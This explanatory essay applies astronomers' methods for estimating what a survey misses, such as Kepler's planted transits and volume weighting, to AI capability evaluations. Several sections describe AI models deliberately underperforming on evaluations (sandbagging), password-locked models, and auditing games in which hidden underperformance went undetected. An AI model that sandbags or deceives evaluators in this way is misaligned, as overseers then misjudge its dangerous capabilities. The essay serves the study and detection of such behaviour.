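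Mythos Preview provides some evidence that dangerous abilities are easy to detect. The skill that led Anthropic to restrict access to the model showed clearly on the browser test, while the weaker form of the same skill in Opus 4.6 barely registered. But examples like this cannot settle the question, because people can only cite dangerous abilities that have been detected. The known cases therefore over-represent easily detected abilities, just as a star catalogue over-represents luminous stars.

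Detectability may also rise and then fall as an ability grows. Bova and colleagues suggest that a system with a limited ability to deceive may show it only in favorable situations, so evaluators need a wide range of tests to find it. Evidence becomes easier to find once the system can deceive people in many settings, then harder to find if it learns to deceive the evaluators themselves. The paper doesn't measure this pattern, but it cites Apollo Research's 2024 tests, which found AI systems deliberately underperforming on evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

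## Planting known signals to measure what a test misses

Bova and colleagues calculated what happens when tests become less sensitive as danger rises, but they could not estimate the sensitivity of any real set of tests. Astronomers measure a survey's sensitivity through injection and recovery. They add artificial signals of known strength to real data, run their normal search and count how many it finds. Plotting the fraction found against signal strength gives the survey's selection function.

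### Artificial planets in Kepler's data

NASA's Kepler telescope watched almost 200,000 stars for nearly four years. When a planet passes in front of its star, the star dims slightly, which astronomers call a transit. Kepler's software looked for dips that recur at regular intervals and combined them into a single signal, whose strength is roughly

$$x = \frac{\text{depth of one dip}}{\text{noise during one dip}} \times \sqrt{\text{number of dips}}$$

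The software reported a signal only if it had at least three dips and a strength above 7.1. An Earth-sized planet blocks 84 millionths of the light from a Sun-sized star. If the noise is 30 millionths and the telescope records four dips, the signal's strength is 5.6, too low to be reported. A planet 40% wider blocks about twice as much light, so its signal has a strength of 11.

Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*, ran the final test of this software. They planted one artificial planet in the data for each of 146,295 stars. For most stars, they drew an orbital period between half a day and 500 days, then chose a planet size that would give a signal strength between 0 and 20. They dimmed the recorded pixels at the times when the planet would have crossed its star and ran the search as usual. They counted a planet as found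 if the software reported a signal with matching timing.

The software found 45,281 of them, or 31%. This is not Kepler's completeness, because the astronomers deliberately made many signals too weak to detect so that they could see where detection begins. They fitted the recovery rate with the curve

$$P(x) = \frac{c}{\Gamma(a)}\int_0^{x/b} u^{a-1}e^{-u}\,du$$

where $c$ is the level at which the curve flattens out, and $a$ and $b$ determine where it rises and how steeply. For quiet stars with at least four transits and orbits shorter than 350 days, $a = 33.54$, $b = 0.2478$ and $c = 0.9731$. The table shows values calculated from this curve. Its last column is one divided by the recovery rate, which is the correction to the planet count.

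| Expected strength | Share recovered | Planets that each detection represents |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4% | 25 |
| 7.1 | 20% | 5 |
| 8 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 9 | 68% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 85% | 1.2 |
| 12 | 96% | 1.04 |
| 15 | 97% | 1.03 |

By this curve, the software would find the Earth-sized planet about 2% of the time and the one 40% wider about 93% of the time.

The software finds 20% of the signals planted exactly at the threshold. With purely random noise and a perfect search, it would find half, because noise would push half of them over the threshold. It finds fewer partly because it tries only a limited set of periods and durations, so it rarely matches a signal exactly. The recovered signals typically measured 95% of their expected strength.

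The recovery rate also depends on the star and the orbit. For strong signals, it levels off at about 97% for the quietest stars and 90% for stars with more variable light. It is 95–96% for most orbits up to 300 days but 87–91% for the longest, which matters for counting planets like the Earth. Christiansen and colleagues suggest leaving out 37,804 of the noisier stars to get a sample with uniformly high completeness. As with a volume-limited sample, this gives up data to make the correction smaller and more reliable.

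Astronomers can also plant signals to find out which stage of a search loses them. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline I* (2013) found that the early stages left the strength of individual transits almost unchanged, so any large losses had to come from the later search for repeating dips. Another program then picks out the signals that are likely to be planets. According to *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VII. The First Fully Uniform Catalog* (2015), correcting for the planets this program wrongly rejects changes estimates of how common planets are by only about 5%.

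A recovery curve applies only to the software that produced it. Completeness dropped moderately in one version of Kepler's software and recovered in the next, so Christiansen and colleagues insist on matching each catalogue with its own test. The curve also depends on how signal strength is defined. *The California-Kepler Survey. III. A Gap in the Radius Distribution* (2017) obtained a recovery curve 15 to 25% lower than an earlier one, mostly because it calculated signal strength differently.

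### From five detections to 25 planets

Suppose that Kepler's software detects five planets in a group with a 20% recovery rate. The best estimate of how many such signals were in the data is 5/0.2, or 25. If there are $N$ signals and the software finds each with probability $p$, the standard error of this estimate is

$$\frac{\sqrt{Np(1-p)}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{N(1-p)}{p}} = \sqrt{\frac{25 \times 0.8}{0.2}} = 10$$

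With so few detections, the uncertainty is lopsided. Exact binomial probabilities give a 95% range of 10 to 54 signals. If there were only nine, the software would have less than a 2.5% chance of finding five or more, and if there were 55, it would have less than a 2.5% chance of finding five or fewer.

The recovery rate is also an estimate. If it came from recovering 20 of 100 planted signals, its standard error is 4 percentage points. That raises the error on the total only from 10 to about 11. Most of the error comes from having just five real detections, so planting thousands more signals would hardly reduce it.

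The calculation also assumes that all five detections are planets. If two are false alarms, the estimate falls from 25 to 15. A search that accepted every signal would have perfect completeness but couldn't separate planets from false alarms, so Christiansen and colleagues also planted 43,834 decoys that imitate pairs of stars eclipsing each other.

The planted planets all pass in front of their stars, but most real planets do not. A planet in Earth's orbit around a Sun-like star has about a 1 in 215 chance of having an orbit that lines up with our view. If all 25 planets had such orbits, they would represent about 5,400 planets. Injection cannot measure how many planets are missed this way, because they produce no signal for the telescope to detect. Astronomers can calculate the number from geometry, but evaluators have no similar formula for abilities that none of their tasks would reveal.

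### Models with planted abilities

Evaluators can plant an ability in a model and then check whether their methods find it. Researchers train the model so that it shows the ability only when the prompt contains a password. The password lets them confirm that the ability is there, and they then try to bring it out without using the password. If $s_0$ is the model's ordinary score, $s_1$ its score with the password and $s$ its score after elicitation, the share of the ability recovered is

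$$R = \frac{s - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

A model that scores 30% normally, 70% with the password and 60% after elicitation has revealed three quarters of its planted ability.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They planted abilities in models with about seven billion parameters and tried to recover them by further training. On programming and mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred, perhaps because a model learns much less from a one-letter answer than from a full solution. Training on one subject usually restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

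Recovery was worse when the demonstrations were poor. Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, produced scores above that model's own but often far below the planted ability, no matter how many answers the researchers used. Tests of very capable models could have the same problem, because there may be nobody who can write good enough demonstrations.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to check answers. It recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining programming errors when the model's ordinary answers were sometimes good. It worked less well in mathematics, where the model's ordinary answers were very bad, and it failed when those answers were random text, because it had no successes to reward.

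*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) added a type of test model called circuit-broken. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites the paper as further evidence that a few demonstrations can recover a planted ability. Researchers still use its models, and *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) treats the circuit-broken type as the limit of what its own method can reliably handle.

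Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) also work on a model's internal activity instead of retraining it, in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They recorded the activity of four open models under instructions to answer correctly, and again when the models had a reason to answer wrongly. They then identified the attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) whose connections changed most between the two conditions. Switching off a small share of these heads recovered more of the lost accuracy than switching off randomly chosen ones, in all 16 combinations of model and analysis method. Accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 percentage points.

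Both methods rely on examples of the same model using the ability and not using it. Researchers can produce these at will when they have planted the ability, but an evaluator looking for an unknown ability may have no example of the model using it.

### A test with deliberate underperformance

Unlike a star, a model may underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A sensitivity curve measured on cooperative models does not cover that case. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, simulated sandbagging with planted abilities. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, did worse on some tests than they could. The other three were decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, but no hidden ability. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming.

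The second team spent up to 160 person-hours without permission to train the models and classified only one of the five correctly. It missed Cedar and wrongly suspected all three decoys. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers, and changing the prompts improved some decoys more than it improved Cedar. When the team could train the models, it identified Cedar but still classified only two of the five correctly. It ran out of time to try training on the one task where Oak was underperforming.

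Later analysis showed that a single demonstration of the right task would have exposed Oak too. The table compares the two main studies.

| Method | Greenblatt and colleagues, 2024 | Taylor and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Not tested | Unreliable |
| Training on one good demonstration | Often recovered most of the ability, except on multiple-choice questions | Recovered all of it in both models |
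| Training on other tasks | Usually worked if those tasks were also locked | Worked for Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks, but not for Oak, which did so on one |
| Reinforcement learning | Worked if the model sometimes succeeded | Not tested |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | Not tested | No improvement |

The success with a single demonstration is encouraging but comes from only two models, both built from the same Llama model. Even if the two models were independent, two successes out of two would be compatible with a true recovery rate as low as 22%, at 95% confidence.

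Training also improved models that were not deliberately underperforming. One decoy gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. Almost any model could learn to win at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always made the same moves and the model could copy the winning game. An evaluator who only wants to know how well a model can perform may not need to distinguish these models from ones that were hiding their ability, so Taylor and colleagues recommend training to remove possible underperformance instead of relying on detecting it.

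The results also show a weakness in the recovery score. Oak gained 13 percentage points on its task with the password, but 35 points after one demonstration. By the formula, training recovered 270% of the planted ability. The training must have either taught Oak something or brought out an ability that the password did not. The strength of a planted ability has to be measured with a test, whereas astronomers choose the strength of the signals they plant.

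### Missing parts of the curve

These studies show which elicitation methods work better, but they do not provide a curve like Kepler's. The closest result is that Cedar's gains from training were larger on tasks where it had been underperforming more. A full curve would require many models with the same ability planted at different strengths.

Suppose an evaluator plants an ability with a 10% success probability in each of 100 models and gives every model five attempts. If the attempts are independent and chance is the only obstacle, about 41 of the models should succeed at least once. If only 20 do, the evaluation is missing about half of the abilities it should detect for some other reason, such as poor prompts or a small token budget. Comparing the recovery rate of planted planets at Kepler's detection threshold with the ideal rate of 50% reveals the same kind of loss.

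Creating 100 such models would cost much more than adding dips to a star's recorded light. A cheaper approach is to use natural abilities that a more sensitive test has already found. AISI came close to this when it compared token budgets on its short cybersecurity tasks. An evaluator could take all the tasks solved with the large budget and measure what share a smaller one also solves. This method cannot reveal abilities that the more sensitive test also missed.

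### How realistic are the planted signals?

Planted abilities may be easier to recover than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do well at the hidden task, which may have made the ability unusually easy to elicit. Their models could also follow a simple rule about when to show the ability, whereas a natural ability may depend on context in complicated ways. In an experiment with very small models, recovering an ability took two to four times as many demonstrations if the lock had been part of the model's training from the start. Even then, few demonstrations were needed, but the result suggests that abilities planted late in training make elicitation methods look better than they are.

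The models that Taylor and colleagues studied had learned directly when to do badly, so they did not have to reason about it. A model that works this out for itself might be easier to catch, because it might reveal its intentions in its reasoning. But it might also adapt to attempts to elicit its abilities. Natural examples could help settle the matter, but researchers know of few. In one example from 2022, researchers found that some models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated.

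Astronomers also doubt that their artificial signals match real ones. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline II* (2015) describes planted planets with perfectly circular orbits, around stars that were equally bright from center to edge. Neither is true of most real systems. The CHIME team's artificial radio bursts are also too simple.

The Kepler astronomers also checked whether their averages hid important differences. Besides planting one planet per star, they ran about 600,000 tests on each of roughly 100 stars and about 2,000 on each of 30,000 others. These tests showed how much recovery depends on the type of noise in a star's light. Christiansen and colleagues accept that there may be other influences they haven't found. An evaluator could do the equivalent by planting abilities in several model families and varying how and when the training happens. Even then, the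 evaluator would not be testing the model that people will use, because planting an ability means retraining the model.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering the risks from its models up to July, shows what happens when nobody has measured an assessment's sensitivity. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) as low. The previous rating was very low, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The argument in the *Risk Report* begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But the report's limitations include that those capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

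METR published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were adequate. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

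That doubt greatly reduces the value of a reassuring result. Suppose the chance that the risk is high is 10% before testing, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test detects a high risk 95% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 0.6%. If it detects it only 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 7%. Without a measured detection rate, readers do not know which figure is closer to the truth. The reviewers' main reason for reassurance has a similar problem, because the evidence that a model's capabilities are limited also comes from tests that may miss some of them.

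Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Based on some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That March, METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic report had relied partly on Claude Opus 4.6 having been in use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record has a detection limit too, because a rare failure may not happen within a few weeks and a subtle one may go unnoticed. To help measure what its assessment misses, Anthropic could run it in full on models with deliberately introduced misalignment and on harmless decoys, then publish how many of each it classified correctly.

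This would not solve every problem with the report. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risks from models automating AI research were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's best tests of that ability had become too easy for its models, so the company needed harder tasks there.

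## Estimating what lies below the detection limit

Once astronomers know how sensitive a survey is, they can use its detections to estimate how many objects it missed. Dividing five detected planets by a 20% recovery rate gives 25, and a similar calculation corrects for distance. For each star, the astronomer works out the greatest distance at which it would still have entered the catalogue, and the volume $V_{\max}$ within that distance. The estimated number of stars per unit of volume is then

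$$\phi = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{V_{\max,i}}$$

In the invented catalogue of 1,000 luminous stars and 100 faint ones, the survey could detect luminous stars throughout a volume of 1,000 units, but faint stars in only one unit. Dividing each count by its volume gives one luminous star and 100 faint stars per unit. The true ratio is therefore 100 faint stars to every luminous one, although luminous stars outnumber faint ones ten to one in the catalogue.

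*Malmquist bias and Eddington bias* (Wall, 2013) estimates the error for each class as about one divided by the square root of the number of stars detected, which gives 3% for the luminous stars and 10% for the faint ones. A volume-limited sample would contain only one luminous star, with an error of about 100%, so weighting makes much better use of the data. In most real surveys, the estimates are least certain for the faint classes, because these contain few objects and each object has a large weight.

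The method assumes that the stars are spread evenly through space and that the astronomer knows the survey's limit. A common check compares $V$, the volume within a star's actual distance, with its $V_{\max}$. If both assumptions hold, the ratio $V/V_{\max}$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and its average is 0.5. If the survey is less sensitive than the astronomer thinks, too many stars will have low ratios.

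### A class with no detections

Suppose space also contains a third kind of star, one ten-thousandth as luminous as a faint star. The survey can detect it only out to a hundredth of the distance, and so in a millionth of the volume. If there are 10,000 of these stars per unit of volume, the survey has a 1% chance of detecting one.

Usually the survey will detect no stars, and the weights will add up to zero. When it does detect one, that star will have a weight of a million, and the estimate will be 100 times too high. The average over many surveys is correct, but no single survey gives an estimate near 10,000.

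The astronomer can still calculate an upper limit. By the rule of three, a survey that detects nothing is compatible with up to three expected detections, at 95% confidence. Three detections in a millionth of a unit of volume corresponds to three million stars per unit. This limit is correct, but it is 30,000 times the actual density of the faint stars, so it does little to narrow the estimate.

### Dim galaxies

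Galaxies complicate this problem because their light is spread over an area of sky. A large galaxy may emit a lot of light in total and still be hard to distinguish from the background. Surveys once missed most disc galaxies with low surface brightness, meaning brightness per unit area of sky. Freeman's law, an old rule based on the galaxies that surveys did detect, held that the centres of nearly all disc galaxies had about the same surface brightness.

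O'Neil and Bothun (2000), in *The Space Density of Galaxies*, applied volume weighting to 43 dim galaxies. They counted a galaxy as detectable if the part brighter than the survey's limit would look wide enough. For galaxies of the same physical size, $V_{\max}$ is then proportional to the cube of the difference in magnitudes between the brightness of the galaxy's centre and the limit. A galaxy whose centre is 2 magnitudes brighter than the limit is therefore detectable in 512 times the volume of one whose centre is 0.25 magnitudes brighter.

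After weighting, galaxies with centres about 22 times dimmer than Freeman's value were as common as those that matched it. These were the dimmest galaxies the survey could detect, and the dimmest group contained only one. O'Neil and Bothun regard that detection as highly significant because it was so unlikely. It is good evidence that such galaxies exist, but much weaker evidence of how common they are. A single detection is compatible with an expected number from 0.03 to 5.6, so the density of this group could be as much as 40 times lower than the estimate or more than five times higher.

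The result also depends on where the survey's limit lies. O'Neil and Bothun measured the limit by searching simulated images that contained known galaxies. If they had assumed a limit one magnitude too faint, the dimmest galaxies would have seemed rarer, because the calculation would have treated galaxies too dim for the survey to detect as absent. They suspect that a similar error explains why an earlier survey, which detected no galaxies near its stated limit, found fewer dim galaxies.

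### When the correction misleads

*Systematic Biases in Galaxy Luminosity Functions* (Dalcanton, 1997) describes a mistake in the weighting. Astronomers often measured only the light from the part of a galaxy that was brighter than a fixed surface brightness. This light fades faster with distance than the inverse-square law they assumed. The atmosphere blurs small images, which pushes more of their light below the limit, and the expansion of the universe dims the surface of distant galaxies, by a factor of two at a redshift of 0.2. A galaxy therefore drops out of the survey at a smaller distance than the calculation predicts. If its true maximum distance is half the assumed one, $V_{\max}$ is eight times too large and the estimated density is eight times too low.

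Dalcanton simulated surveys of known populations to measure the effect. The error was slight for galaxies with centres five magnitudes brighter than the limit, and severe for those with centres only one magnitude brighter. A survey would under-represent the dimmer group by a factor of ten unless astronomers analysed that group separately. The error also grows with distance. Since astronomers see distant galaxies as they were long ago, the error can make the galaxy population appear to have changed over time.

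The usual check, that the average of $V/V_{\max}$ is near 0.5, may not reveal the problem. The missing light also makes each galaxy seem less luminous than it is, which reduces its calculated $V_{\max}$. The two errors can cancel so well that the average stays near 0.5 even when the densities are badly wrong. The full distribution of the ratio does reveal the problem, because it slopes when it should be flat. Dalcanton saw such a slope in the published data of one survey.

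An evaluator who corrected for missed long tasks would face the same risk, because the correction would depend on how quickly success falls with task length, and that rate differs between models.

### The selection function in a likelihood

Instead of scaling up the detections, an astronomer can start with a theory, calculate what the survey should have detected and compare that with the catalogue. For a class of stars with density $\Phi$, Rix and colleagues write the expected number of detections as

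$$\Lambda = \Phi\,V_{\text{eff}}, \qquad V_{\text{eff}} = \int \hat n(\mathbf{x})\,S(\mathbf{x})\,d^3\mathbf{x}$$

Here $S$ is the selection function for stars of that class at position $\mathbf{x}$, and $\hat n$ describes how the density varies from place to place. The Poisson formula used earlier for radio bursts, with $\Lambda$ in place of $\lambda$, gives the probability of detecting exactly $N$ stars. Viewed as a function of $\Phi$, this probability is called the likelihood. It is greatest when $\Phi = N/V_{\text{eff}}$. This equals the weighted estimate when the stars are spread evenly and the limit is sharp. The likelihood also works when the selection function is gradual, when the stars are unevenly spread, or when $N$ is zero, since the probability of detecting no stars is $e^{-\Lambda}$.

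Rix and colleagues used this method on white dwarfs, the slowly cooling remains of stars like the Sun, whose luminosities vary by a factor of about 10,000. They divided the stars into a grid of 14,400 cells by luminosity and colour, and calculated $V_{\text{eff}}$ for each cell. In the raw catalogue, the most common white dwarfs had an absolute magnitude of about 11. After the correction, the peak was at about 15, which is 40 times less luminous. They repeated the analysis with stricter and looser requirements for distance accuracy, which gave samples of 9,000 to 80,000 stars, and the densities agreed.

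They argue that knowing how complete a survey is matters far more than having a complete one. A random two thirds of a catalogue gives the same densities as the whole, as long as the calculation corrects for the missing third. A volume-limited sample of white dwarfs, by contrast, would have discarded 90% of the usable stars at magnitude 13 and 99% at magnitude 10.

The estimates depend on the assumed distribution in space, but only slightly for cells with detections. Replacing an even distribution with one that thins out above and below the Milky Way's disc changed $V_{\text{eff}}$ by about 15% for luminous white dwarfs and 1% for the faintest. For cells without any detections, Rix and colleagues give an upper limit of $1/V_{\text{eff}}$, which would be $3/V_{\text{eff}}$ at 95% confidence.

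Assumptions matter much more below the detection limit. Suppose three theories make different predictions about the third kind of star in the invented survey.

| Predicted stars per unit of volume | Expected detections | Chance of detecting none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% |

A survey that detects none of these stars slightly favours the lower predictions but rules out none of the theories. If an astronomer uses one of the theories to estimate how many stars went undetected, the estimate will simply repeat that theory's prediction. The selection function shows how little the survey has tested the theory, but it does not give the number of undetected stars.

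### Runs that reach the token budget

A run that reaches its token budget stays in the record as censored data, unlike an undetected star. Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten runs at a task and stops any run that reaches 10 million tokens. Four runs succeed, after 1, 2, 5 and 8 million tokens, and the other six reach the limit.

The successful runs used 4 million tokens on average, but this understates what the task typically takes, because more than half of all runs were still unfinished at 10 million. The median is therefore above 10 million tokens, by an unknown amount. Counting each unfinished run as 10 million gives an average of 7.6 million, which is only a lower bound on the true average.

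The average token use of the successful runs also understates how many tokens it takes to get a success. The ten runs used 76 million tokens in total, or 19 million per success, almost five times that average. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) reports this ratio as Token-to-Success.

Medical statisticians handle unfinished cases with the Kaplan–Meier estimate. In a clinical trial it gives the share of patients still alive after a given time. Here it gives the share of runs that have not yet succeeded after $t$ tokens:

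$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

At each point $t_i$ where a run succeeds, $n_i$ is the number of runs still going just before it and $d_i$ is the number that succeed at that point. If every run has the same budget, the result is the share of runs without a success, which is 60% for the ten runs at 10 million tokens. The method is more useful when budgets differ. Suppose three of the six unsuccessful runs came from an earlier series with a budget of 4 million tokens.

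| Tokens used (millions) | Runs still going | What happens | Estimated share not yet successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | One succeeds | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | One succeeds | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | Three reach their limit | 80% |
| 5 | 5 | One succeeds | 64% |
| 8 | 4 | One succeeds | 48% |

The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the success rate at 10 million tokens is 52%. It includes the three short runs for as long as they lasted, on the assumption that they would then have done as well as the others. Counting those runs as failures would give 40%, and leaving them out would give 57%.

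That assumption is reasonable if the limit did not depend on how the runs were going. If the evaluator had stopped those three because the model was repeating itself, they would probably have failed anyway, and 40% would be closer to the truth. McFadyen and colleagues stopped some runs for this reason in their tests of larger token budgets.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses Kaplan–Meier curves to measure how many steps agents take, up to a limit of 20, before they make a claim that ends the exercise. It also reports the area under each curve, which is the average number of steps up to the limit. For the ten runs with equal budgets, the corresponding figure is the 7.6 million tokens calculated above. This average includes every run, not just the successes, but it is comparable only between tests with the same limit.

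### Runs that would never succeed

Some runs would fail however many tokens they had, whereas every patient in a medical study eventually dies. The Kaplan–Meier curve does not distinguish these runs from those that would succeed with more tokens, and it ends at the largest budget tested. An evaluator needs an assumption to tell the two kinds of run apart or to estimate success rates at larger budgets.

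Success may arrive at a constant rate, like the decay of a radioactive atom, which for the ten runs would be one success per 19 million tokens. Alternatively, half of all runs may be unable to succeed, perhaps because of a bad early choice, while the others succeed at a higher constant rate. The second row of the table assumes this higher rate is one success per 6.2 million tokens.

| Assumption | Success by 5 million | By 10 million | By 20 million | By 100 million |
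|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run would eventually succeed | 23% | 41% | 65% | 99.5% |
| Half the runs never would | 28% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Observed | 30% | 40% | Not tested | Not tested |

The results of the ten runs are only 6% more probable under the second assumption than under the first. The two assumptions' predictions for 100 million tokens differ by a factor of two, but only longer runs could show which is right.

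*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* instead assumes, in its simplest model, that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a person would take. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks should then succeed 99% of the time on 52-second tasks. Confirming a rate that high would take about 300 successes in a row, well beyond what most evaluations measure.

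Counting the runs that reached the limit shows how much a larger budget could matter. *ClawBench* (2026) gave eight models 30 minutes for each of 153 everyday online tasks. GLM-5 ran out of time on 48.4% of the tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 2.0%. If extra time affected only these runs, it could raise GLM-5's score by at most about 48 percentage points and Haiku 4.5's by at most two. Haiku 4.5's other failures were runs that ended on their own.

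### Following up a random sample

An evaluator who can't extend every unfinished run can extend a random sample of them. Suppose 500 runs reach their limit, and the evaluator continues 50 of them with ten times the budget. If six then succeed, each represents ten runs, so an estimated 60 of the 500 would have succeeded with the larger budget, with a standard error of about 22. Astronomers use the same kind of weighting for volume, but here the evaluator chose the probability of detection and so knows it exactly.

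In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) use random follow-up to predict an upper bound on the number of steps an agent will need for a new task. They want the bound to be high enough for 90% of tasks. Treating every unfinished run as having exceeded its bound would make the bounds needlessly high, while ignoring unfinished runs would make them too low. Instead, they choose at random which runs to follow as far as the bound, and weight each result by one divided by the probability that its run was chosen.

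In tests on software problems and medical searches, the bounds from weighting alone held more often than the 90% target, so they were higher than necessary. Lotan and colleagues got lower bounds that held closer to 90% of the time by adding a model's estimate for the runs they had not followed and adjusting how they spent the budget. Their guarantee applies to the average over all tasks, not to each task separately.

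The method requires every run to have at least a small chance of follow-up. If an evaluator never continued runs on the hardest tasks, no weighting could account for those runs, just as it could not account for a kind of star that the survey never detected. Runs that need more than the extended budget also stay hidden.

### Splitting a task into milestones

When a task is too hard for complete runs to produce any successes, an evaluator can test its milestones separately, as in the Gemini evaluation described earlier. If the milestones must come in a fixed order, the probability of completing the task is

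$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\cdots P(M_k \mid M_{k-1})$$

where each factor is the chance of passing a milestone after passing the one before. An agent with a 10% chance at each of four milestones would complete the whole task once in 10,000 tries, but ten attempts at one milestone would reveal its ability about 65% of the time.

Phuong and colleagues introduced this method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The task that the Gemini models failed was to implement a research paper. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, the 2024 paper put the chance of completing it in one run below one in 2,700, with 97.5% probability. An evaluator who used complete runs would need about 10,000 failures in a row to support a limit that low. The method needs fewer runs because it multiplies the limits for the milestones, so its result depends on whether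 that multiplication is justified.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested this on ten easier tasks, mostly with GPT-4o. They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone, then compared the two estimates. When they counted a complete run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the milestone estimates were good, and the measured success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval in only one of the ten tasks.

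They then counted a run as successful if its final answer was correct, which is what a user would care about. The measured rate fell outside the interval in seven of the ten tasks. The milestone method consistently gave estimates that were too low, because agents found routes to the answer that skipped the expected milestones. If an agent solves a task 10% of the time by the planned route and 20% of the time by another, the milestone estimate will be 10%, but the true rate is 30%. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a strong natural order, so they expect the problem to be worse in more complex work, such as fixing a large program.

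Phuong and colleagues also proposed a method for tasks that an agent cannot complete even in stages. The agent suggests several possible next actions, ranked by how probable it finds them, and an expert picks the first useful one. If the expert picks suggestion number $i$, the method multiplies the estimated probability of success by $1/[i(i+1)]$. This factor is one half even when the agent's first suggestion is good, so after ten steps an agent that needed no help would have an estimated success probability of at most 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates bore little relation to measured success rates and were always too low, which is worse than being too high when testing for dangerous abilities.

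### What a failure erases

In their October 2026 paper, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that what happens over many attempts depends on how much progress an agent loses when it fails, so it can't be predicted from a limit for one run alone. They take the same four milestones with ten failures each and ask how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%.

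If the agent starts again from the beginning after every failure, it needs four successes in a row. The forty failures are compatible with a success probability of up to 8.8% at each milestone, at 97.5% confidence, if all four are equal. In $B$ attempts, a series of four successes can end at $B-3$ different points, so the chance of completing the task is at most

$$(B-3) \times 0.0881^4$$

This stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185.

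If the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed, it needs only four successes, with any number of failures between them. The limit is then 10 attempts. The same test results are compatible with a 0.6% chance of completion within 100 attempts if failures erase all progress, and a 98% chance if they erase none.

Many real tasks lie between these extremes. An attacker who has broken into one computer on a network may keep that access after a later step fails, but may lose all access if the owner notices. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the agent would be used before estimating risk from a set of failures.

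The amount of testing needed also depends on whether a failure resets the agent's progress. To show that an agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task in a million attempts, an evaluator would need to observe about 1,200 failures if each failure resets progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

All these figures assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent will never do better at a milestone in real use than it did from the prepared starting point. The test does not check this assumption, which could be wrong because an agent might learn from its failures or reach a milestone in a better position than the one the evaluator prepared. The calculation also excludes alternative routes, which Højmark and colleagues found to be common even in tasks with a strong natural order.

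### What an evaluation report should publish

The methods above need more information than a single score. The table gives examples of what an evaluator could publish instead, using invented results.

| Usual result | More informative result |
|---|---|
| Solved in 40% of runs | 10% by 1 million tokens, 20% by 2 million, 30% by 5 million and 40% by 8 million; the other six runs reached the 10-million limit |
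| 0 successes in 10 runs | Success probability below 26% at 95% confidence, with up to 10 million tokens per run |
| Dangerous ability not found | Not found; the same test found the ability in 20 of 50 models in which evaluators had planted it at a 10% success probability |

*RoboARC* (2026), a set of physical puzzles for AI agents that control robots, already reports success against effort. It gives the share of puzzles that each of seven agents had solved after 5 minutes, 10 minutes and so on up to the full time limit. In one of its two settings, the agents solved 52% of trials overall but only 24% within the first hour. Three agents were still improving when time ran out, and in that setting the agents' ranking depended on the time allowed.

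Such a curve may understate how well agents perform under short time limits. The agents could check how much time they had left and paced themselves for the full limit. An agent given only an hour might have worked faster and scored higher than the curve shows at one hour. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent performs under a short limit should test it under that limit.

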